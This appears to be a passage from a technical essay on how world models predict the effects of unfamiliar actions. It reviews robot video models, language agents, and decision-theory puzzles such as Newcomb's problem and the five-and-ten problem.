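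The prior helped in part by keeping the search close to actions that were common in training. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, simulated sequences that followed the prior had smaller prediction errors than those from free search. MuZero could therefore play well with a model that was unreliable for less common actions. He et al. warn that their findings may not apply to systems with additional training objectives.

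Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, later trained a decoder to turn the internal states of such models back into boards and screens. They studied Go on a small board, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The decoded pictures were clearer for positions from recent play than for positions from early training, which the final agents no longer reached. In Gomoku, the pictures blurred when the search placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after the game had ended. All the models became less accurate as they simulated further ahead, and the Atari models lost accuracy faster.

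Guei and colleagues found a second reason why MuZero plays well despite these errors. Its search averages over many simulated positions, which can cancel out overestimates and underestimates but can't correct a model that consistently misjudges an action. In Go, the errors largely cancelled out. In Pong, averaging made little difference, but the errors stayed within a limited range. Larger searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move, possibly because errors had built up.

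### How the range of tasks sets the requirement

The MuZero agents don't contradict the theorem, because each had only one game to play and one score to maximise. How much an agent has to know about an action depends on whether that action's effects matter to any of its tasks.

If the driver only wants to stay in her lane, she should brake as long as an unbraked car slides more often than a braked one. Knowing that braking leads to a slide 2 per cent of the time, she needs to know only that the figure for holding speed is higher. But suppose she starts making deliveries, and braking costs her one minute. With fragile goods, a slide costs as much as a five-minute delay. If p is the probability that an unbraked car slides, she should hold her speed only if

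5p < 1 + 5 × 0.02, or p < 0.22

A slide is half as bad when the van is empty, which raises the threshold to 0.42. The true probability is 0.3, so a competent driver brakes when the goods are fragile and holds her speed when the van is empty. To get both jobs right, she has to know that p lies between 0.22 and 0.42. More jobs with different stakes would narrow the range further.

The paired goals of Richens and colleagues set such thresholds for every action in every state. Ordinary tasks could do the same if their gains and losses varied enough, which partly answers the complaint that the theorem's goals are unnatural. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) addresses the range between one task and all tasks, proving that an agent able to achieve a limited set of intended outcomes must have a partial world model. The three-mode controller, for example, would need to predict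 a third hold only if one of its goals required one.

For a system that follows instructions, the relevant range is the set of instructions it carries out reliably, which may be much narrower than the set it accepts.

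## What do trained world models predict for unfamiliar actions?

A robot world model takes a camera image and a list of commanded movements, and generates a video of what will happen next. Engineers use such models to test and train robot policies without using real robots. Most of the training videos show skilled demonstrators completing tasks, so the model may be less accurate for movements they rarely make, even though taking commands as input makes it look like a model of the environment. MuZero's models, as we saw, were least accurate for the actions their agents rarely took.

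### Commands the demonstrators never gave

To check a generated video, we need to know what the same command would really have done. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, get this from RoboTwin, a physics simulator for two-armed robots that can replay any command from the same starting state, whether or not it succeeds. Their test, WorldEcho, has 1,750 commands for 50 tasks, which come from five sources:

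- the expert demonstration for that starting state;
- an expert demonstration for a different starting state;
- expert actions with small changes;
- the actions of a trained policy;
- samples from everything the robot can feasibly do.

A separate network estimates the position and angle of each gripper from every frame. On the simulator's own videos, it is accurate to about 3 millimetres and 1.4 degrees. Chen and colleagues then measure how far the gripper's path in the generated video departs from the true path, allowing for small differences in timing. If the arm is blurred, broken or vanishes, they give the video a fixed penalty instead.

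Six models trained only on expert demonstrations all did worse when tested on the other four kinds of command. The path error rose by 0.010 to 0.035 metres (the score also includes a weighted term for rotation), and the share of broken videos rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Some failures looked convincing, with the arm moving smoothly to the wrong place.

When Chen and colleagues retrained the same six models on a broader range of actions, all of them improved on both measures. However, the broader training set contained the same kinds of variation as the test. The result is good evidence that training on unfamiliar actions helps with those actions, but the experiment didn't test how the models would handle another kind.

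### Success that should not happen

A robot that closes its gripper too loosely should drop the cup. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, use the term optimism bias for a model's tendency to show success anyway. They define it as a probability:

optimism bias = P(the video shows success | the actions would really fail)

One test of trained world models keeps the starting image the same but spoils a successful command in one of six ways: too little grip force, early release, a slip while carrying, unsteady contact, a tilted wrist or overshooting the object. Vision-language models then judge the predicted videos, and they agree with human experts more than 85 per cent of the time.

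The table shows eight of the twelve configurations that Yang and colleagues tested. The last column is 100 minus their score for resisting the bias. "2B" and "14B" mean 2 and 14 billion parameters. GR-1 is a humanoid robot whose demonstrations mostly show success.

| Model | Correct actions: task completed (%) | Failing actions: success shown anyway (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | 14.0 | 51.3 |
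| DreamDojo 2B, further trained on GR-1 | 92.0 | 76.9 |
| DreamDojo 14B | 18.0 | 87.2 |
| DreamDojo 14B, further trained on GR-1 | 92.0 | 87.2 |
| Cosmos 14B on GR-1, numerical commands | 54.0 | 84.6 |
| Cosmos 14B on GR-1, text commands | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Wan 2.1 14B, text commands | 58.0 | 12.8 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni, text commands | 100.0 | 64.1 |

Further training on GR-1 made both DreamDojo models much better at showing a task completed under correct actions, but it made the smaller model more optimistic and left the larger one as optimistic as before. Using a larger model didn't reduce optimism either.

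There are reasons for some caution about the exact figures. The untuned DreamDojo 2B completed only 14 per cent of tasks under correct actions but supposedly showed success in 51 per cent of the failing cases, so success can't have been counted the same way in the two columns. Nearly all the bias scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test cases per model, so a ten-point gap would be a difference of about four videos. The text models also had an easier task in one respect, because their instructions described the failure in words.

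Yang and colleagues suggest an explanation. If v is the video, o the starting image and a the command, a model trained mostly on successes may learn something like

p(v | o, a) ∝ p_prior(v | o) × p_residual(v | o, a)

The first factor is what usually follows such a scene, and the second is the effect of the command. To use invented numbers, suppose success follows a scene 50 times as often as failure in the training data, and a command that misses the cup should divide those odds by 10,000. If the model has learned to divide them by only 10, its odds of success after a miss are still 5 to 1, and the cup rises in 83 per cent of its videos. The mistake adds very little to the training loss, because demonstrators hardly ever miss. As in the steering example, a model can fit such data almost as well by ignoring the command. The benchmark shows the bias but doesn't test this explanation.

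### Training on outcomes that nobody recorded

The obvious remedy is to record more failures, but this is slow and expensive on real robots. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, try to do without them. They first train a video model on 2,232 hours of robot recordings, and then apply what they call counterfactual post-training:

1. They take a recorded movement, shift or rotate the gripper's final position, and compute the joint movements that lead there from the original start.
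2. The model generates several videos for this new command.
3. A second network scores each video for visible defects in the robot, the objects and their interaction. It learned to do this from human labels.
4. Reinforcement learning makes videos with fewer defects more likely.

Nobody knows what the new command would really have done, but some predictions are still visibly wrong, such as one in which a scanner rises with a gripper that never touched it.

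Li and colleagues tested the model on 160 altered commands. Three people judged each video without knowing which model had made it. The share of videos with a defect in the interaction between robot and object fell from 48 per cent before the post-training to 6 per cent after it. GE-Sim 2.0, an existing model, had such defects in 7.5 per cent of its videos, which is two more videos than the post-trained model.

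The arm followed the altered commands about equally well in both versions, but in the first, objects behaved unrealistically in almost half the videos even though the gripper moved to the right place. WorldEcho would miss most of these errors because it tracks the gripper and checks that the arm looks intact, but doesn't check what happens to objects such as the cup.

The method has a limit of its own, because the reward measures whether an outcome is plausible. Suppose an altered command brings the gripper to the very edge of a cup. A video in which the cup slips and one in which it holds may both be free of defects, and the reward then has no reason to prefer the true one. In the terms used earlier, the human labels supply outside knowledge that rules out some rival environments and leaves others in place. (Li and colleagues add that the reward network can miss errors hidden from the camera.)

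### Useful rankings from flawed predictions

A developer choosing the best of several policies may not need every video to be right. Li and colleagues ran four policies on three RoboTwin tasks, each with ordinary and with randomised surface textures. Ten runs in each of these 24 conditions produced 240 action trajectories, of which 96 succeeded in the simulator. The researchers then gave the starting images and complete trajectories to DreamTrue and to Ctrl-World, an earlier robot world model, and people judged whether each generated video showed success.

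| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in success rate (percentage points) | 12.92 | 7.08 |
| Failures shown as successes, out of 144 | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures, out of 96 | 13 | 11 |
| Rank correlation with the true success rates | 0.850 | 0.937 |

An error of 7.08 points amounts to less than one run in ten. The improvement doesn't measure the effect of counterfactual training, because the two models also differ in how they represent actions and in many other ways.

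Ctrl-World turned 18 per cent of failures into successes, but its ranking was still good. We can see why from its error rates. If they were the same for every policy, a policy with true success rate s would appear to have the rate

0.865s + 0.181(1 − s) = 0.181 + 0.684s

A policy with a true success rate of 20 per cent would appear to succeed 32 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 60 per cent would appear to succeed 59 per cent of the time. The weaker policy's success rate is overestimated, but the two policies are ranked correctly. A rank correlation over 24 conditions overstates how well policies are ranked, though, because part of it comes from recognising which tasks are hard.

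Evidence from real robots is similar. *OSCAR* (Wu and Gao, 2026) replayed the recorded actions of seven policies in a world model and used GPT-5 to judge the resulting videos. The rank correlation with the policies' places on a public leaderboard was 0.750, and the ordinary correlation of success rates was 0.852.

In both studies the model received actions from a run that had already happened, which may have made the prediction easier. A robot that misses a cup often reaches for it again, so a second reach is evidence that the first one failed. A model that sees the whole list of actions can use this evidence, but a planner can't, because it has to predict the result of the first reach before anyone has decided whether to reach again.

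Training a policy inside the model is also more demanding than ranking finished policies, because training pushes the policy towards any behaviour the model wrongly rewards. Chen and colleagues tried to improve a real robot's policy for putting pens in a holder using a Ctrl-World model trained only on expert data, and the success rate fell from 72 to 64 per cent. With their own model, WorldSync, it rose to 88 per cent. WorldSync also did better on three other real tasks, by 12 to 20 points. Each rate comes from 25 trials, so a 12-point difference is three trials.

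### Coverage, conditioning and accumulated error

A model can fail on an unfamiliar action for different reasons. Its training data may contain nothing like the action. It may have had suitable data and still respond too weakly to the command. It may also predict each short step well but go wrong over many steps. Several experiments help to separate these causes.

WorldSync combines broader data with two additions to training that are meant to make the video model respond more strongly to commands. The first is a small side network that uses the video model's internal features to predict how the grippers will move. This network isn't given the command, so it can predict the motion accurately only if the features already reflect the command's effects. Chen and colleagues remove it after training.

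The second addition uses pairs of recordings, A and B, that start from the same scene and continue with different actions. The video model learns by receiving a video x mixed with noise ε and outputting ε − x. If both recordings get the same noise, the noise cancels when we subtract the two correct outputs:

(ε − x_A) − (ε − x_B) = x_B − x_A

The training penalises the squared difference between this quantity and v_A − v_B, where v_A and v_B are the model's actual outputs. Chen and colleagues compute it at the point where the input is pure noise, so the two inputs differ only in the command. A model that ignores the command gives the same output twice and incurs the full penalty.

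They tested the parts separately on ten tasks. The combined error includes the penalty for broken videos.

| Training | Combined error | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Expert data | 0.0352 | 0.0314 |
| Broader data | 0.0264 | 0.0204 |
| Broader data and paired recordings | 0.0214 | 0.0176 |
| Broader data and side network | 0.0232 | 0.0172 |
| Broader data and both | 0.0193 | 0.0138 |

Broader data reduced the combined error by 25 per cent, and the two additions together reduced the remaining error by 27 per cent. So even with wide coverage, a good part of the error came from how the model used its data.

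Across all 50 tasks, WorldSync's combined error was only slightly lower than that of DreamDojo with the broader data (0.0234 against 0.0237). DreamDojo had a lower path error than WorldSync (0.0151 against 0.0176), and Cosmos-Predict2.5's was lower still (0.0127). WorldSync led overall because it produced fewer broken videos. The published averages are consistent with a penalty of about 0.3 per broken video, roughly ten times a typical path error, so a different penalty could change the ranking.

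Wu and Gao isolated the form of the command. They trained the same video model on the same robot data and changed only how it received the actions. In one version the actions arrived as a compressed code, and in another as a moving line drawing of the robot's skeleton, aligned with the video frame by frame. The skeleton version had a squared pixel error about 2.7 times smaller. Its rank correlation with the real leaderboard was also higher, at 0.750 instead of 0.643, although with seven policies a few swapped places account for the difference. (The compressed code had a slightly higher ordinary correlation.)

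Li and colleagues traced some of their model's prediction error to inaccurate camera positions. The model receives each command as a rendered picture of the robot, and the camera positions recorded in public datasets are often slightly off, so the rendered robot doesn't line up with the real one. On one dataset, correcting the camera positions when using the model, without retraining it, reduced the error in the gripper's position from 7.7 to 5.8 pixels. Correcting the training data as well reduced it to 4.6 pixels.

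Errors can also carry over from one part of a long video to the next, because a model usually generates a few seconds at a time and starts each new chunk from the last frame of the one before. In training that frame comes from a real recording, but in use the model generated it, and it may contain mistakes. If each of eight chunks had a 5 per cent chance of an error that all later chunks inherit, about a third of the videos would end up wrong, even if every action were familiar.

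In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat accumulated error and missing coverage as separate problems. To improve coverage, they add recordings of a policy's own attempts, including failures. To reduce accumulated error, they train the model on sequences that start from its own generated frames. They also add a critic, a network that compares whole generated sequences with real ones under the same actions. Ordinary training counts every pixel equally, but the few pixels where a gripper meets an object often decide the outcome, so the critic works on features that represent how a scene changes. When they continued ordinary training instead, the pixel error kept falling slowly, but the model soon stopped getting better at telling successful commands from failing ones.

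This ability was measured as the chance that a successful command scores higher than a failing one. That chance was 71 per cent for the model without these changes and 85 per cent with them, and the average error in object positions fell by 39 per cent.

Another option is to accept that some videos will be wrong and give them less influence. In *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a network estimates how unreliable each generated chunk is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and training reduces the reward accordingly. On three sets of simulated tasks, policies trained this way succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time on average, compared with 60.9 per cent for the best alternative and 48.7 per cent before training. This limits the damage from bad predictions, but the world model learns nothing new about the actions.

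### Language agents that predict their own observations

An agent built on a language model may act by typing commands or calling software tools, and it observes the text that comes back. Its runs record the result of every action, so they can serve as training data without extra labeling. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a method, RWML, that uses these runs. The agent first attempts each training task several times. RWML splits the runs into triples of history, action and next observation, and drops most of the triples that are easy to predict. The same language model then receives a history and an action, reasons about what will happen, and writes the observation it expects. It earns a reward of 1 if a standard text-comparison model scores the prediction as close enough in meaning to the real observation, and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend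 on whether the agent completed the task.

The researchers tested RWML on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and on τ²-Bench, where the agent handles customer service requests. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Predicting the exact words of observations | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Rewards for completing tasks | 81.0 | 38.0 |
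| RWML, then rewards for completing tasks | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Learning to predict observations made the agent better at acting, both on its own and when followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. The method in the second row used the same triples as RWML but made the agent worse, so the gain depended on how the agent learned from the data.

These scores come from runs in which the agent chose its own actions, so they don't show whether its predictions would hold for actions it would reject. The training data are policy-conditioned too. The agent picked its actions with some randomness and attempted each task three or six times, so the data include some actions it seldom takes but none that it always avoids. To test a counterfactual model, we would give it actions the agent avoids and compare its predictions with what the environment returns.

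Implicit world modelling, one of the methods that RWML's developers used for comparison, includes some training on actions that an expert would not take. It starts from an expert's runs, has the agent propose alternative actions along the way, and trains the agent to predict their results as well as to imitate the expert. Because the agent proposes the alternatives, they are still limited to actions that a policy tends to choose. In the RWML developers' reproduction, agents trained this way completed 83.1 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, against 82.5 per cent for imitation alone, and the two methods were about equal on τ²-Bench. The method's own developers had reported clearer gains on ALFWorld, of about five points on familiar kinds of task and six on unfamiliar ones.

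Some systems, such as PaW (mentioned in *Dual-Frontier* by Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), improve the agent's policy and its predictions at the same time. Others keep the world model separate. Qwen-AgentWorld, for example, is a language model built to predict the results of actions for agents in general, so it can serve agents with different habits. Zhu and colleagues used it to propose and evaluate alternatives to the actions two smaller agents had chosen. This comes closer to testing actions an agent would not take, although it tests the proposals and the predictions together.

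### Blaming the planner or the model

If an agent plans with a world model and gets a poor result, the model may have misled it, or it may have planned badly with an accurate forecast. Zhu and colleagues define the two contributions by imagining that the same planner had received a perfect model. Let J* be the best achievable return, J° the return the planner would get with a perfect model, and Ĵ the return it actually gets:

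J* − Ĵ = (J* − J°) + (J° − Ĵ)

The first bracket is the part of the loss due to the planner, and the second is the part due to the model. The second part can be negative because a wrong forecast sometimes leads a poor planner to a good action.

They prove that the agent's traces may not determine either share. In a road version of their example, a driver has three routes home, and her navigation app predicts that she will be late on all of them. She considers only the first two, and takes the first if they look equally good. The first route always makes her late, the second gets her home on time with probability 1 − λ, and the third always gets her home on time.

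If λ = 0, an accurate app would have sent her down the second route every evening, so the app accounts for the whole loss. If λ = 1, an accurate app would have changed nothing, because she never considers the route that works, so her planning accounts for the whole loss. For values in between, her planning accounts for a share λ of the loss and the app for 1 − λ. But in every case she takes the first route, arrives late, and sees the app's forecast confirmed.

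The traces are the same whatever λ is, as they are for any environments that agree on every supported action. Any estimate of λ therefore has an expected error of at least 1/2 in one of the two extreme cases. Knowing exactly how the driver and the app work doesn't help. She can learn λ only by trying the second route.

### When to act on a forecast

An agent doesn't have to settle who is to blame in order to decide whether to follow a particular forecast. Zhu and colleagues compare a proposed action with the one the agent would otherwise take, and accept the proposal only if

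S − B − ξ > 0

S is the proposal's predicted advantage, B is an allowance for errors in the world model, and ξ is an allowance for random variation between repeated forecasts. If S = 0.6, B = 0.3 and ξ = 0.24, the agent accepts the proposal. If B were 0.4, it would keep its original action and could collect more evidence about this one comparison.

The rule looks at the decision because overall accuracy is a poor guide. A tiny error can reverse the order of two nearly equal actions, while a large one may concern something that affects neither. The allowance also has to grow with the length of the plan. If every predicted transition may be wrong by up to ε (in total variation, the largest error in the probability of any event) and the reward at each step is at most 1, the predicted return over H steps can be wrong by up to

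H(H − 1)ε / 2

With ε = 0.01 this is 0.45 for ten steps and 1.9 for twenty.

Zhu and colleagues set B for the tool-using agents by comparing predicted advantages with real ones on a fifth of the requests and choosing an allowance large enough to cover most of the errors. If later requests resemble these, the chance that the agent accepts a proposal that brings no improvement stays below a chosen limit. That limit applies across all requests, so with a limit of 5 per cent and an agent that accepts one proposal in ten, up to half of the accepted proposals could be useless or harmful.

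The agents had to produce correct calls to software tools. Each agent wrote a call, then Qwen-AgentWorld proposed a revised call and predicted the consequences of the revision. The table shows the percentage of requests completed correctly on three benchmarks.

| Agent | Which call it used | BFCL v4 | API-Bank | NexusRaven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | its own | 69.12 | 64.96 | 56.29 |
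| Llama-3.1-8B | always the revised one | 22.50 | 66.73 | 63.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | chosen by the rule | 78.12 | 98.62 | 98.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | its own | 76.38 | 71.26 | 74.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | always the revised one | 21.88 | 67.52 | 62.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | chosen by the rule | 79.38 | 98.92 | 97.80 |

Always accepting the revision severely lowered scores on BFCL v4. On API-Bank and NexusRaven, it helped Llama a little and hurt Qwen3. These losses came from bad proposals as well as bad forecasts. A simpler rule accepted a revision when repeated outputs agreed. It did nearly as well as the full rule on API-Bank and NexusRaven, but on BFCL v4 both agents scored far lower with it than without any revision.

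The published figures are inconsistent, however. Another of the simple rules, based on the model's confidence, accepted 99.61 per cent of the revisions to Llama's calls on API-Bank. Its success rate should therefore be within 0.39 percentage points of the rate for always accepting. But Zhu and colleagues report 88.58 per cent success for the confidence rule and 66.73 per cent for always accepting, and they say that all the rules chose from the same proposals. The other two benchmarks show the same conflict. Some of the figures must be wrong or come from different proposals, so the collapse on BFCL v4 and the near-perfect scores elsewhere are both unreliable.

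The experiments in small artificial worlds, with 16 states and four actions, are easier to interpret because the true value of every action is known. Accepting every proposal with a positive predicted advantage did harm in 5.1 per cent of 11,520 requests, and the rule reduced this to 0.3 per cent. The experiments also included 400 pairs of worlds that produced the same traces and differed only in the effect of one untried action. Without trials of that action, attributions of the loss were correct 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. With enough trials, they were always correct. Halving the size of an improvement quadruples the number of trials needed to certify it.

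## What if the environment responds to the policy itself?

So far we have assumed that the road responds the same way to a given pedal, whoever presses it. This assumption can fail when other people know how a driver tends to behave. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same way every day, and the records may well favour careful driving. But if the streets fill with cars that are always careful, people learn that they can cut in front of them. Journeys then take longer than they did on the careful days of the trial, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

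If other drivers know the car only from trips that are in its history, they are responding to the history, which the channel μ(o ‖ h, a) already takes into account. But they may also know the policy in some other way, perhaps from reading about it or from meeting other cars of the same model. Then the same action after the same history can have different consequences under different policies. Each policy π still has an ordinary environment channel, μ_π(o ‖ h, a), but no single channel is correct for every policy.

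### A predictor and two boxes

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already filled the opaque box if it expected you to one-box, and left it empty otherwise. Whatever the opaque box holds, two-boxing gets you $1,000 more than one-boxing. But people whom the predictor expects to one-box leave with much more money than those it expects to two-box.

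Bell and colleagues use smaller sums, with 5 in the transparent box and 10 or nothing in the opaque one. Their predictor reads the agent's policy. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing then pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 5, so the policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | The policy earns |
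|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing pays 5 more in every row, yet the best policy is always to one-box.

Suppose an agent decides by tossing a fair coin, and we have a long record of its choices and payoffs. In this record, one-boxing averages 5 and two-boxing averages 10. Both actions are supported, and the coin carries no evidence about what is in the box, so the record has neither of the faults we met earlier. Its averages are correct for the coin-tosser. But if we reweight them to predict other policies, we get 5 for always one-boxing and 10 for always two-boxing. The true figures are 10 and 5, so a longer record would only make us more confident of the wrong ranking.

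As we saw, a policy that gives every action a positive probability lets us recover the whole environment channel from the joint process. But with this predictor, we recover only μ_π for the policy that produced the traces. The factorisation theorem of Baltieri and colleagues still holds, since it concerns one fixed policy, but we can't reuse the recovered channel for a different policy. A second record, from an agent with p = 0.9, would at least show that the payoffs depend on the policy. A straight line through the two records gives the right answer at p = 1, but only because the relation happens to be linear.

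In most versions of the problem, the predictor instead guesses the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor doesn't foresee. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary environment can describe these versions. They consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can make effectively random choices while a predictor can read the probabilities from the program's source code.

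### Policies that survive their own evidence

Bell and colleagues study what ordinary reinforcement learning does in such environments. In a Newcomblike decision process, the next state and the reward may depend on the policy as well as the current state and action. They consider value-based learners, which estimate how good each action is in each state and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate.

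Let q_π(a | s) be the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s when the policy is π. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one given that policy:

π(a | s) > 0 only if q_π(a | s) = max_b q_π(b | s)

The term comes from a school of decision theory that holds, roughly, that a rational decision must still look best once you take into account that you have made it. In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always two-box.

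Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be strongly ratifiable. The theorem assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate for every action, which usually requires it to keep exploring. If some other action were better under the final policy, the estimates would eventually reflect that and the learner would change its policy. A learner of this kind can't settle on one-boxing, and if it settles on two-boxing, it earns 5 when it could have earned 10. Exploration would have corrected the driver's mistake of avoiding the back road, but here it leads the learner away from one-boxing, because an agent that usually one-boxes earns about 15 each time it tries two-boxing.

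A learner that eventually stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, so the learner could keep one-boxing.

If small changes in the policy have only small effects on the environment, a strongly ratifiable policy always exists, but a learner may never reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, you choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death predicts your policy and waits for you in one of them. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to flip a fair coin and survive half the time. An ε-greedy learner, which takes the action it thinks best except with a small probability ε, never mixes evenly and so never converges. With ε = 0.01, Death finds it 98 per cent of the time.

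Softmax learners, which choose each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value, do better. As a "temperature" parameter falls, they favor the highest-valued actions more strongly. In a variant where dying in Aleppo is worth 5, the best policy is to go there two times in three, and simulated softmax learners found it reliably if the temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem where the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, and the learner moves away from it whenever it gets close. They prove that a broad class of learners, including softmax learners, almost surely never settles there.

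### Making the policy an input

One way to keep the idea of a counterfactual world model is to enlarge the channel's input:

μ(o ‖ h, a, π)

The Newcomblike decision process already has this form, and its rewards are defined even for actions that π never takes. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, also let the environment simulate the agent and respond to what the agent would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments, and they propose a set of these environments to test that ability.

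With the enlarged channel, an agent can compare whole policies instead of single actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that does this. It ranks policies by their worst-case value over a set of hypotheses. In their version of Newcomb's problem the boxes hold 1 and 10, and the predictor has accuracy α, so it expects one-boxing with probability

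r = (2α − 1)p + (1 − α)

The policy earns 10r + 1 − p, which rises with p when α is above 0.55. At α = 0.9, always one-boxing earns 9 and always two-boxing earns 2. The agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested.

Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn and faced no uncertainty that would call for worst-case reasoning. The experiment therefore mainly shows the value of comparing policies.

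Learning the enlarged channel would be much harder. An environment with 20 states and five actions has about 95 trillion deterministic policies, and data recorded under one policy covers only that policy. A learner therefore needs to assume something about how the environment responds, such as that other drivers react only to how often a car gives way. Bell and colleagues suggest learning to predict value as a function of the policy, but leave open how practical this would be.

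### Five dollars or ten

Another difficulty arises when the agent can predict its own choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 note or a $10 note.

Suppose the agent values each option by its expected payoff given that it takes that option. If it already knows that it will take the $10, then taking the $5 has probability zero, and the expected payoff of the $5 is 0/0, which is undefined. The agent therefore can't compare its options. The same division failed for the driver who always brakes.

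An agent that reasons by logical proof can go further wrong. Suppose it knows its own program, which works like this:

1. Search for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y".
2. If a proof turns up with x greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If S had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of S would then be true, because the agent would get $5. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can also prove the statement. So S has a proof, and an agent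 that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5.

The driver kept her false belief about the back road because she lacked evidence. But this agent knows what both notes are worth, and *Embedded Agency* points out that more learning or thinking would not correct its error.

One reply is that an agent should never be certain of its own choice. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) requires every possible decision to have a positive probability, on the grounds that even someone who has inspected a program can't guarantee it will run as expected. This removes the 0/0, but the result may still be misleading. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit it. Suppose the rays also do $20 of damage. If the agent takes the $10, it must have been hit, which leaves it with a net loss of $10, so taking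 the $5 looks better. The cosmic rays are a confounder, and making them rarer doesn't change the comparison.

Another reply is to supply the action from outside, as the environment channel does. The channel returns $10 for the input "take the $10", whether or not the agent ever takes it. An agent could also learn what each action returns by occasionally flipping a coin to choose one. Both methods solve the five-and-ten problem, but they require a clear boundary between the agent and its environment. If the environment contains a predictor or a copy of the agent, changing the action while holding everything else fixed may describe a situation that could never arise.

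### Agents that predict themselves

Some recent theories give the agent a model of its own behaviour. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) propose Self-AIXI, a variant of the idealised planner AIXI. It has a weighted mixture of possible environments and uses a second mixture, of possible policies, to predict its own actions. Instead of searching through its whole future as AIXI does, Self-AIXI chooses the action that would be best now if it went on to behave as its self-model predicts. Each choice improves slightly on the predicted behaviour, and the self-model learns to predict the improvements.

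Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two main assumptions. The first is that the mixture of policies includes Self-AIXI's own policy. The second is that the agent does not fall too far short of optimal play after a single departure from its usual behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average shortfall after the worst next action must be less than about 1.11 times the shortfall after the action the agent would normally take. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the second assumption holds except in exotic cases. In five test environments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three and matched it in two.

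Self-AIXI keeps the agent and the environment apart, since its actions change its beliefs only about its policy and its observations change its beliefs only about the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation. Its hypotheses are "universes", each of which generates both the actions and the observations, so it takes a joint model as basic. To predict what follows an action, the agent first treats the action as evidence about which universe λ it is in:

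w(λ | h, a) ∝ w(λ | h) λ(a | h)

An agent that treats its own actions as interventions leaves out the last factor. In the game with the prize and the frog, including this factor misled a learner that confused its own choices with an expert's, but here it can help. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's predictor gives equal weight to two universes. In one it always one-boxes and the opaque box is full, and in the other it always two-boxes and the box is empty. With the factor included, the agent expects 10 if it one-boxes and 5 if it two-boxes, so it makes the better choice even though the policy isn't an input.

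The paper's main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents that care only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither agent knows at first that the other is a copy. Each assigns prior probability α to the other being a copy and 1 − α to the other's policy having been drawn independently from the same pool. An agent cooperates when it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

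Suppose α = 0.2. Both agents start by defecting, and each round in which they act alike is evidence that they are copies. If m is the share of policies in the pool (by prior weight) that would have defected in every round so far, the probability of a copy is

α / (α + (1 − α)m)

If m falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over three rounds, this probability rises to 0.33, 0.45 and 0.56. Both agents cooperate from the fourth round on. With a small enough α they would defect forever, so the outcome depends on the prior.

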